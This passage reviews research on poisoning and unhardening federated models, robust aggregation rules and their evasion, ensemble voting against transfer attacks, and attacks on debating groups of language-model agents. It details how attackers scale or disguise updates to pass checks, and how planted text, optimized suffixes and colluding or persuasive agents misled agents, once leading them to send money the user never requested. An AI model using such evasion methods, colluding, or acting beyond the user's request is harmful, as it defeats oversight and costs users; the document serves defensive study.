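The attacker needs a non-robust model that still labels clean inputs well, and has to make the server adopt it. Suppose 40 clients with equal amounts of data are near the end of training, so honest updates hardly change the model. One parameter is 1.00 in the shared model and 0.60 in the attacker's. If the attacker sends 0.60, the average only falls to 0.99. If the attacker instead multiplies the difference by 40, it sends 1.00 + 40 × (0.60 − 1.00) = −15.00. The average of this value and 39 values of 1.00 is 0.60.

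Kim and colleagues had one client do this in a single round. The federations had 20 to 50 clients, so the attacker made up 2% to 5% of them.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Robust accuracy before | Robust accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.805 | 0.850 | 0.427 | 0.004 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.415 | 0.389 | 0.106 | 0.004 |
| CelebA | 0.809 | 0.822 | 0.516 | 0.001 |
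| Fake News | 0.728 | 0.786 | 0.380 | 0.056 |

Clean accuracy rose on three of the four datasets, so a server that tracked only clean accuracy would have seen an improvement.

In this test the attacker already had an ordinarily trained model. Kim and colleagues call that unrealistic, because clients in such a federation receive only the robust model. They therefore let a small group of clients train a copy of the robust model among themselves for ten rounds. In the first five rounds, half of the group's images were adversarial examples labelled with the model's own wrong predictions, which removed its robustness. The last five rounds used only clean images, to restore clean accuracy. Groups of one to five clients could remove the robustness, but the smallest groups lost clean accuracy because they had little data.

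### Rules that replace the average

A value of −15.00 among values near 1.00 is easy to spot. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of unusual updates. Suppose four honest clients send 0.80, 0.90, 1.00 and 1.20 for one parameter, and an attacker sends 9.00.

| Rule | What the server does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Adds the values and divides by five | 2.58 |
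| Median | Takes the middle value | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest | 1.03 |
| Krum | Picks the update with the closest neighbours | 0.90 |

The median and trimmed mean treat each parameter separately, as *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) explains, whereas Krum compares whole updates. For each of the n clients' updates, Krum adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other updates, where f is the number of clients the server expects to be malicious. It keeps the update with the lowest total. Here Krum uses the two nearest neighbours and keeps 0.90, whose total is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The server has to choose f in advance, which *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) identifies as a drawback.

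Both the median and the trimmed mean stopped the one-round attack. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 0.416 with the median and 0.423 with the trimmed mean, almost the same as without an attack.

### Attacks that stay within the normal range

An attacker who sends 0.85 instead of 9.00 looks like an honest client but still moves the median from 1.00 to 0.90. Small shifts like this can add up over many rounds. In the repeated version of unhardening, the attackers move the shared model only part of the way towards the non-robust one each time. Kim and colleagues found that this works because robustness declines gradually as the shared model moves from one to the other.

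The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 rounds of attack. Clean accuracy stayed between 0.78 and 0.83 throughout.

| Malicious clients, out of 40 | Values trimmed at each end | Trimmed mean | Hybrid rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.011 | 0.078 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.120 | 0.225 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.010 | 0.081 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.121 | 0.237 |

In all four tests, the attackers outnumbered the values trimmed at each end, so some false values could always survive. The standard guarantee for the trimmed mean requires the server to trim at least as many values at each end as there are attackers. These results mostly show what happens when the server trims too few values for the number of attackers. But on CIFAR-100, ten attackers among 50 clients reduced robustness somewhat even when the server trimmed ten values at each end.

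The median held up well unless more than half of the clients were malicious. Kim and colleagues nevertheless focus on the trimmed mean, which they consider better for privacy because it is a linear function of the updates, so the server does not need to see them individually. This is doubtful because trimming requires the server to sort the clients' values, which is not a linear operation.

A hybrid aggregation rule uses the median for the five of 21 layers in which robust and ordinary models differ most, and the trimmed mean for the rest. Replacing those five layers in a robust model with those from an ordinary model cut its accuracy under attack from 0.427 to 0.083. The hybrid rule helped in every test but never preserved much more than half of the original robustness.

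### Models that only look robust

Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *FAT*, tested aggregation rules in a federation of 51 clients with adversarial training. One rule was Bulyan, which uses Krum to select a set of updates and then takes their trimmed mean. They tested each rule against the largest number of attackers it can tolerate in theory. The table gives robust accuracy in percent on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images.

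| Rule | Attackers | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, attack | Fashion-MNIST, no attack | Fashion-MNIST, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | None | 90.92 | Not tested | 69.41 | Not tested |
| Trimmed mean | 24 | 92.82 | 46.20 | 69.07 | 50.54 |
| Bulyan | 12 | 92.71 | 79.01 | 69.97 | 60.09 |
| Krum | 24 | 81.82 | 0.29 | 70.02 | 4.19 |

The attackers got past the trimmed mean and Bulyan by sending values 1 to 1.5 standard deviations below the average, close enough that the rules did not filter them out. With the trimmed mean, clean accuracy on MNIST was still 93.98% when robust accuracy had halved. Bulyan did best, but it was tested against only half as many attackers.

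Krum adopts one client's update unchanged, which allows a more ambitious attack. The attackers used defensive distillation, a broken defence that hides a model's gradient, and retrained only the layer with the fewest weights so that their update stayed close to the honest ones. On MNIST, the resulting model had a robust accuracy of 81.99% under ordinary PGD, as good as Krum's result without an attack, so testing only with ordinary PGD would not have revealed the attack. When the testers rescaled the logits to recover the gradient, robust accuracy fell to 0.29%.

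A rule that tolerates a large minority of malicious clients can still fail if only a few clients take part in each round. Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues simulated 500 clients in *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (2021), with 35% of them malicious and five chosen at random per round. The median of five updates can tolerate two attackers, but three or more of the five are malicious in about 23% of rounds, and the attackers wait for such a round. If only 5% of clients were malicious, a malicious majority would still occur about once in a thousand rounds.

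### Adversarial examples as poisoned training data

Attackers can also poison training with adversarial examples. *How Potent are Evasion Attacks for Poisoning Federated Learning-Based Signal Classifiers?* (Wang, Sahay and Brinton, 2023) tests this on devices that jointly learn to recognize a radio signal's modulation, the way it encodes data. The malicious devices train honestly for 25 rounds, then add a one-step gradient perturbation to each of their signals, keep the true labels and train only on the altered signals. Averaging the devices' updates shifts the shared model towards the altered signals and away from normal ones.

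With ten devices and evenly divided data, one malicious device reduced final accuracy by 11%, and three reduced it by more than 31%. Random noise of the same power did about half as much damage as the three-device attack, and false labels did even less. When each device had data for only three of the ten modulation types, the reductions were smaller, at 5% and 17%, because an attacker could affect only the types it had.

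Wang and colleagues describe the perturbations as imperceptible because they look like noise when plotted, but they are strong. In the 31% result, the perturbation had about 6.5 times the power of the background noise, or 65% of the signal's power. A perturbation with 47% of the signal's power still reduced accuracy by 23%. The study measured accuracy only on unaltered signals and tested no defence, so it does not show whether robustness also fell.

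### Where the malicious nodes sit

In a peer-to-peer network, an attacker's position determines which nodes it can reach directly. The malicious nodes in *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues, 2025) use the same kind of poison as the radio study. They train on images altered with the gradient sign method and ignore the models their neighbours send. The study measured honest nodes' accuracy on clean Fashion-MNIST test images, so it too concerns lost clean accuracy, not unhardening.

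It compared several ways of placing five attackers among 25 nodes:

- **Random.** The attackers take any positions.
- **Central.** They take the best-connected positions, counting connections to other well-connected nodes for more.
- **Spread out.** Each attacker gets a surrounding region of about five nodes, with as little overlap between regions as possible.
- **Spread out, then moved.** The attackers start far apart, and some then move to a more central neighbour.

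When nodes connected only to others nearby, honest nodes ended with an accuracy of 21.4% when the attackers were placed at random, 34.3% when they were placed centrally, 20.6% when they were spread out and 19.9% when they were spread out and then moved. Central placement did the least damage, probably because the central nodes were close together and influenced the same neighbours. In networks with a few highly connected hubs, central placement did the most damage, leaving accuracy at 19.3% compared with 21.1% for random placement. Where links were random, the attackers' position made little difference.

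When a fifth of the nodes were malicious, placing them at random did nearly as much damage as the best strategy. Placement mattered more when there were few attackers. In a 25-node network with two attackers, honest nodes' total accuracy loss over training was almost eight times as large under the last strategy as under the next best.

Unhardening might be less noticeable in such a network, though Piaseczny and colleagues did not test this. A node with four neighbours averages only five models, so an attacker would have to multiply its change by five instead of 40.

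### When honest updates look like outliers

The radio attackers train on perturbed inputs with true labels, and so does every honest client in federated adversarial training. A server that treats updates from this kind of training as suspicious may therefore discard the ones that make the model robust.

Suppose all five clients in the earlier example are honest, but only two have the resources for adversarial training. Those two send 3.00 and 3.20, and the others send 0.80, 0.90 and 1.00. The average is 1.78, which includes some of the protective change. The median is 1.00 and Krum selects 0.90, so both rules exclude that change.

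Kim and colleagues tested a similar case on CIFAR-10, with no attackers. When 15 of 40 clients generated all the adversarial examples, robust accuracy was 14% lower with the trimmed mean and 20% lower with the median than when every client generated an equal share. The uneven training itself may account for part of the drop. Aldahdooh and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Lee, which they say found that defences against Byzantine clients substantially reduce robustness in federated adversarial training.

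The experiments in *FAT* show that the conflict does not always arise. Without attackers, only one of the six combinations of rule and dataset, Krum on MNIST, clearly lowered robust accuracy. Clean accuracy fell there too, and Krum uses only one client's update in each round, which could explain the loss even if no updates were outliers. But all 51 clients had similar data and did the same adversarial training, so their updates were probably similar. Real clients have different data and computing power, so these rules would discard more outlying updates from honest clients.

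### Rules that serve both aims

A server can test the combined model instead of judging individual updates. In *Certified Federated Adversarial Training*, Zizzo and colleagues added a certificate to such a test. The server passes the whole set of permitted changes to an image through the network at once and computes bounds on the resulting scores. The image is certified if the bounds guarantee that the correct label scores highest. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 in percent. PGD had a budget of 8/255, while the certificate covered only 1/255.

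| Shared model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest adversarial training | 72.71 | 40.24 | 60.0 |
| Replaced by a distilled model | 78.35 | 44.17 | 0.0 |
| Replaced by a model with a hidden backdoor | 74.70 | 32.47 | 41.0 |

The distilled model did better than the honest one on both ordinary measures, and the problem showed up only in the certificate. The server skips a round if any accuracy measure falls below 90% of its previous value, or if a related loss changes by more than 10%.

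This method needs data that the server can trust. It is also slow, so the server certified only 100 CIFAR-10 images. An attacker who knew exactly which images these were still could not produce a working CIFAR-10 model that passed. Gradual attacks are a bigger worry, because a model that starts at 40% robust accuracy and loses 9% of its current robust accuracy in each of 20 rounds ends at about 6%, yet passes the accuracy check every time. Zizzo and colleagues assume that attackers cannot coordinate over several rounds in this way, but repeated unhardening is very similar.

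Peer-to-peer networks have no server to run such a test. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025) describes a method in which each node instead requests models from a new random sample of nodes in every round and combines them with a robust rule. Malicious nodes then gain no advantage from their position in the network, whereas the guarantees of earlier methods for sparse networks depend on where those nodes are. The sample has to be large enough that malicious nodes are unlikely to form a majority in any sample during training, but its size only needs to grow with the logarithm of the network's size.

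The method targets attacks during training. Its guarantee covers only whether training converges, not whether the finished model resists adversarial examples. The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10 with up to 20% malicious nodes.

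## Decisions by vote among independently trained models

A malicious node can weaken a shared model only if the other nodes accept its updates. Nodes that train alone avoid this risk and can still combine their predictions by voting on each input. An attacker has to fool enough of the models with the same input or control some of the voters to change the result.

### Three ways to count votes

Suppose three models look at a handwritten "9" and give these probabilities:

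| Label | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "7" | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| "1" | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| "9" | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| All other digits together | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

Three common voting rules give three different answers:

- Hard voting counts each model's top label. Models A and B choose "7" and model C chooses "1", so "7" wins by two votes to one.
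- Confidence-weighted voting multiplies each vote by the model's confidence in it. "7" gets 0.40 + 0.38 = 0.78 and "1" gets 0.80, so "1" wins.
- Average voting takes the mean of each label's probabilities. "9" wins with 0.31, although no model ranked it first, because all three ranked it second.

Under hard voting, a model that is wrong with 99% confidence counts the same as one that is wrong with 51% confidence. The other two rules give the more confident mistake more weight, so an attacker may be able to change the result by making just one model very confident in a wrong answer.

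### Why the models have to fail on different inputs

Suppose an attack fools each of three models on 30% of images, always producing the same wrong label. If the models fail independently, at least two of them are wrong on 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6% of images. With seven models, the majority is wrong on 12.6%. But if all the models fail on the same images, the vote is wrong on 30% of images, however many models take part.

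A majority vote among independent models reduces errors only if the attack fools each model less than half the time. If it fools each one on 60% of images, a vote of three models is wrong on 64.8% and a vote of seven on 71.0%.

Training models separately doesn't guarantee that they fail independently, because they may still rely on the same fragile features.

### Tests with three to seven nodes

Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning Against Transfer Attacks*, divided CIFAR-10 among three, five or seven nodes that never exchanged parameters. Each node tuned its own learning rate (the size of each training step), momentum (how much of the previous step carries over) and weight decay (how strongly the parameters are pulled towards zero). It tried up to 100 combinations in each of two rounds, then used the best one to train for 200 passes over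 its data. The nodes decided by average voting.

In some groups, the nodes also had different architectures, optimizers (the rules for updating parameters) or schedules for changing the learning rate. For comparison, the study included ordinary ensembles, which are groups of models trained with standard public code.

The attacker could not see any voter's parameters, so it attacked surrogate models. The main attack, Common Weakness, computes one change against several surrogates at once. It searches for a region where the loss is high and fairly flat, so that the change still works on a slightly different model. The study also tested two variants, and all three attacks had a budget of 8/255. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then mean robust accuracy under the three attacks.

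| Voting group | 3 nodes | 5 nodes | 7 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.88 / 0.31 | 0.94 / 0.35 | 0.94 / 0.37 |
| Independent tuning | 0.87 / 0.60 | 0.84 / 0.70 | 0.81 / 0.74 |
| Independent tuning, varied architectures | 0.85 / 0.66 | 0.84 / 0.72 | 0.82 / 0.76 |
| Independent tuning, everything varied | 0.85 / 0.66 | 0.85 / 0.67 | 0.82 / 0.73 |

Ordinary ensembles never exceeded 37% robust accuracy, while independently tuned nodes mostly reached 60% to 80%. Adding nodes made the vote more robust but lowered clean accuracy, because each node had less training data.

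Andreina and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each factor contributed to robust accuracy. Independent tuning added about 35 percentage points, and each extra node added about 3. Varying the architecture added less than one point. That effect was not statistically significant, nor were the effects of varying optimizers and schedules. The architecture result is surprising, because using different architectures seems an obvious way to make models fail on different inputs.

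The voting rule also made little difference. For seven nodes with varied optimizers, robust accuracy was 0.76 with average voting or confidence weighting and 0.75 with hard voting. Giving nodes a moderately uneven mix of classes lowered clean accuracy by up to 3 points and left robustness almost unchanged.

In an extended version of the paper, Andreina and colleagues compared the voters' gradients with the surrogates'. For groups in which everything was varied, the average cosine similarity was 0.028 with three nodes, 0.029 with five and 0.020 with seven. Similarity was lowest and robustness highest at seven nodes, but three values are too few to establish a trend.

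### Where the gain comes from

Part of the measured robustness comes from how the study counts successful attacks. An attack succeeds only if it changes the vote's label, so an image that the vote already mislabeled counts as robust if its label stays the same. One seven-node group therefore scored 0.80 under attack, although its clean accuracy was 0.79.

The group mislabelled 21% of clean images. If none of those labels changed, 59% of all images had a label that was both correct and unchanged. The same calculation gives 55% to 74% for the seven independently tuned nodes and 31% to 37% for the ordinary seven-model ensemble, so the independently tuned nodes still do better, but by a smaller margin than before this adjustment.

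A bigger problem is that the regression doesn't separate the effect of tuning from the effect of training on separate data. The paper says in one place that every group divided the data, but in another that each model in an ordinary ensemble had the full dataset. The ensembles' clean accuracy of 0.94 fits the second description. The 35 points attributed to tuning may therefore come partly from training on separate data.

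*Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) makes it possible to separate the two. Zimmer and Karame trained models of the same design on either full or divided CIFAR-10 data, using the same learning rate for every model in a group. The table also covers Square Attack, which queries the victim directly, up to 500 times. Both robustness columns count unchanged labels, as in the earlier study.

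| Models | Data | Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Surrogate attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| 1 | Full | 0.001 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 3 | Divided | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 3 | Divided | 0.001 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 7 | Full | 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 7 | Full | 0.001 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| 7 | Divided | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
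| 7 | Divided | 0.001 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |

With seven models and the usual learning rate of 0.1, dividing the data alone raised robustness to surrogate attacks from 0.00 to 0.63. With three models, dividing the data raised it only to 0.07, and most of the improvement came from lowering the learning rate. Both changes therefore contribute to robustness, by amounts that depend on the number of nodes.

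A lower learning rate also made the models easier to fool with queries. Zimmer and Karame explain this through smoothness, which is how gradually a model's loss gradient changes with its input. Lower learning rates produce less smooth models. Attacks from smoother surrogates transfer to these models less well, but an attacker who can query them directly needs a smaller change to the input to fool them. Andreina and colleagues tested only surrogate attacks, so they could not have observed this weakness.

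The attacks made with the surrogates may also have been too easy to resist. Zimmer and Karame trained the surrogates with default settings, including a learning rate of 0.1. An attacker who suspects that the voters used lower rates on divided data could train surrogates the same way. Li and colleagues found that matching the victim's training method made attacks on federated models much more successful, and the same might happen here.

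Zimmer and Karame searched 100 combinations of settings for one that balanced robustness to the two kinds of attack. For five nodes with evenly divided data, the best combination had a clean accuracy of 0.87 and scored 0.62 under surrogate attack and 0.44 under query attack. Adversarial training scored 7 points higher on the first attack and 24 points higher on the second, with clean accuracy only one point lower. However, tuning needs much less computation than adversarial training, which can take up to 40 hours of GPU time per model.

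The tuning effect on Fashion-MNIST was 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant. But ordinary ensembles already had about 95% robust accuracy there, according to the regression, so the attacks rarely worked and tuning could add little. The evidence for the 35-point gain therefore comes only from CIFAR-10.

### Voters who lie

None of these experiments included a malicious voter. Suppose seven models vote on an altered image that fools two of them, so the correct label leads 5–2. If the attacker also controls one of the other five and switches its vote to the wrong label, the correct label still wins 4–3, but if the attacker controls two, the wrong label wins 4–3. To overturn a unanimous vote, the attacker would have to control four models.

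Average voting can be easier to overturn. Suppose that, with two possible labels, the five correct models each give the right one a probability of 0.6 and the two fooled models each give it 0.4. The right label leads by 3.8 to 3.2. A single corrupted voter that lowers its probability from 0.6 to 0 reverses the totals. If the correct models had instead given the right label 0.95 and the fooled models 0.05, the attacker would again need two voters.

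*Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani et al., 2025) studies this problem with 17 clients, four of which the attacker controls. The server collects every client's probabilities and combines them, for example by taking the trimmed mean for each label. The paper proves that the attacker can change the outcome only on inputs where the top label has a small lead over the second in the honest clients' average. With these numbers of clients and attackers, the outcome is guaranteed not to change if that lead is at least 5.6 times the standard deviation of the clients' probabilities for the label on which they differ most.

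If σ is 0.1, the leading label must be ahead by 0.56. If σ is above about 0.18, the required lead is more than 1, which is impossible, so the guarantee never applies. Differences between models protect a vote against transferred adversarial examples, but they can also leave narrow majorities that a few dishonest voters can overturn.

Dhasade and colleagues also trained a neural network to combine the votes. They treated the clients' probabilities as its input, so a set of false votes is an adversarial example whose budget is the number of corrupted voters. Training works as follows:

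1. The server picks up to four clients at random.
2. It replaces their probabilities with false ones, which it computes with repeated gradient steps to cause the largest loss.
3. It repeats this for several random choices of clients and keeps the most damaging result.
4. It updates the network to give the correct label despite the false votes.

The network's output does not depend on the order of the clients, so there are 2,380 ways to choose four attackers instead of 57,120. The server can therefore train on a small sample of these combinations. When making predictions, the server also applies a trimmed mean inside the network.

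The table gives accuracy in percent under the most damaging of six attacks. AG-News is a collection of news articles sorted by topic.

| Rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 24.6 | 39.3 | 54.9 |
| Median | 27.8 | 41.7 | 53.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.2 | 44.9 | 55.3 |
| Trained network | 48.2 | 49.6 | 77.5 |

The trained network did best on all three datasets, though by less than 5 points on CIFAR-100. It needs labelled data on the server, and the experiments used a held-out 10% of the training set for this. Manifold projection, the most effective defence in Yao and colleagues' tests on split features, did much worse here. The attackers falsified votes but did not alter the input images, so the results do not cover the 5–2 example above, where the attacker does both.

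### Groups of language-model agents

Language models can also vote on an answer, sometimes after debating it. Attacks on these systems usually rely on misleading text that a person could recognize as false, so most are not adversarial examples in the strict sense. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025) describes the closest attack to one. The attacker optimizes a string of text against one known model and adds it to a harmful request, aiming to make a pair of agents classify the request as safe. Only one agent in the pair uses the known model. The method beat a simpler attack in most tests on six such pairs.

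*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of five agents on 100 questions. Each agent proposes an answer, reads the others' answers and revises its own. A coordinating model then reads all five answers and decides. The attacker controls up to three agents and instructs them to argue for wrong answers. The table shows the share of correct answers that the attack turned into wrong ones when every agent used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

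| Attackers' method | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All argue for the same wrong answer | 14.81% | 16.98% | 28.30% |
| Each chooses its own wrong answer | 7.55% | 11.32% | 11.32% |

The coordinator weighs the evidence for each answer instead of counting votes, so three colluding agents out of five succeeded only 28.30% of the time, although they would win any hard vote. In one case, three agents that had read forged documents answered "Clarke", but the coordinator chose the correct answer, "Clauser", which the other two had given. But an attacker who controlled the coordinator succeeded every time.

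Newer models resisted collusion better. Three colluding agents changed 6.90% of correct answers with GPT-5 and 3.28% with GPT-6 Astra. These percentages are consistent with 4 of 58 and 2 of 61 questions, compared with 15 of 53 for GPT-4o. The counts show a clear improvement over GPT-4o but are too small to establish a difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Debate can also spread a mistake. In another of Liu and colleagues' tests, a user asked only for a change of address, but an attacker had planted text in a shared file that led the agents to a bill with a payment instruction. An agent working alone read the bill and changed only the address. In a group of five, two agents at first recommended paying. After the debate, all five recommended it, and the coordinator sent the money.

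On the question-answering tasks, at most 3.26% of the honest agents that started with the correct answer switched to a wrong one. But the attackers there were ordinary models following instructions, and *Persuasion from Within* (2026) shows that a model trained to persuade can do far more damage. One such insider reduced the accuracy of the majority answer from 0.691 to 0.256. The honest agents' own accuracy fell to 0.254, so the insider changed their answers as well as casting its own vote. If the agents had voted without debating, it could have affected the result only through that one vote.

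Three defences that filter suspicious messages raised the honest agents' accuracy to between 0.323 and 0.461. Training the agents adversarially worked much better, giving an accuracy of 0.688 under attack and 0.713 without an attack.
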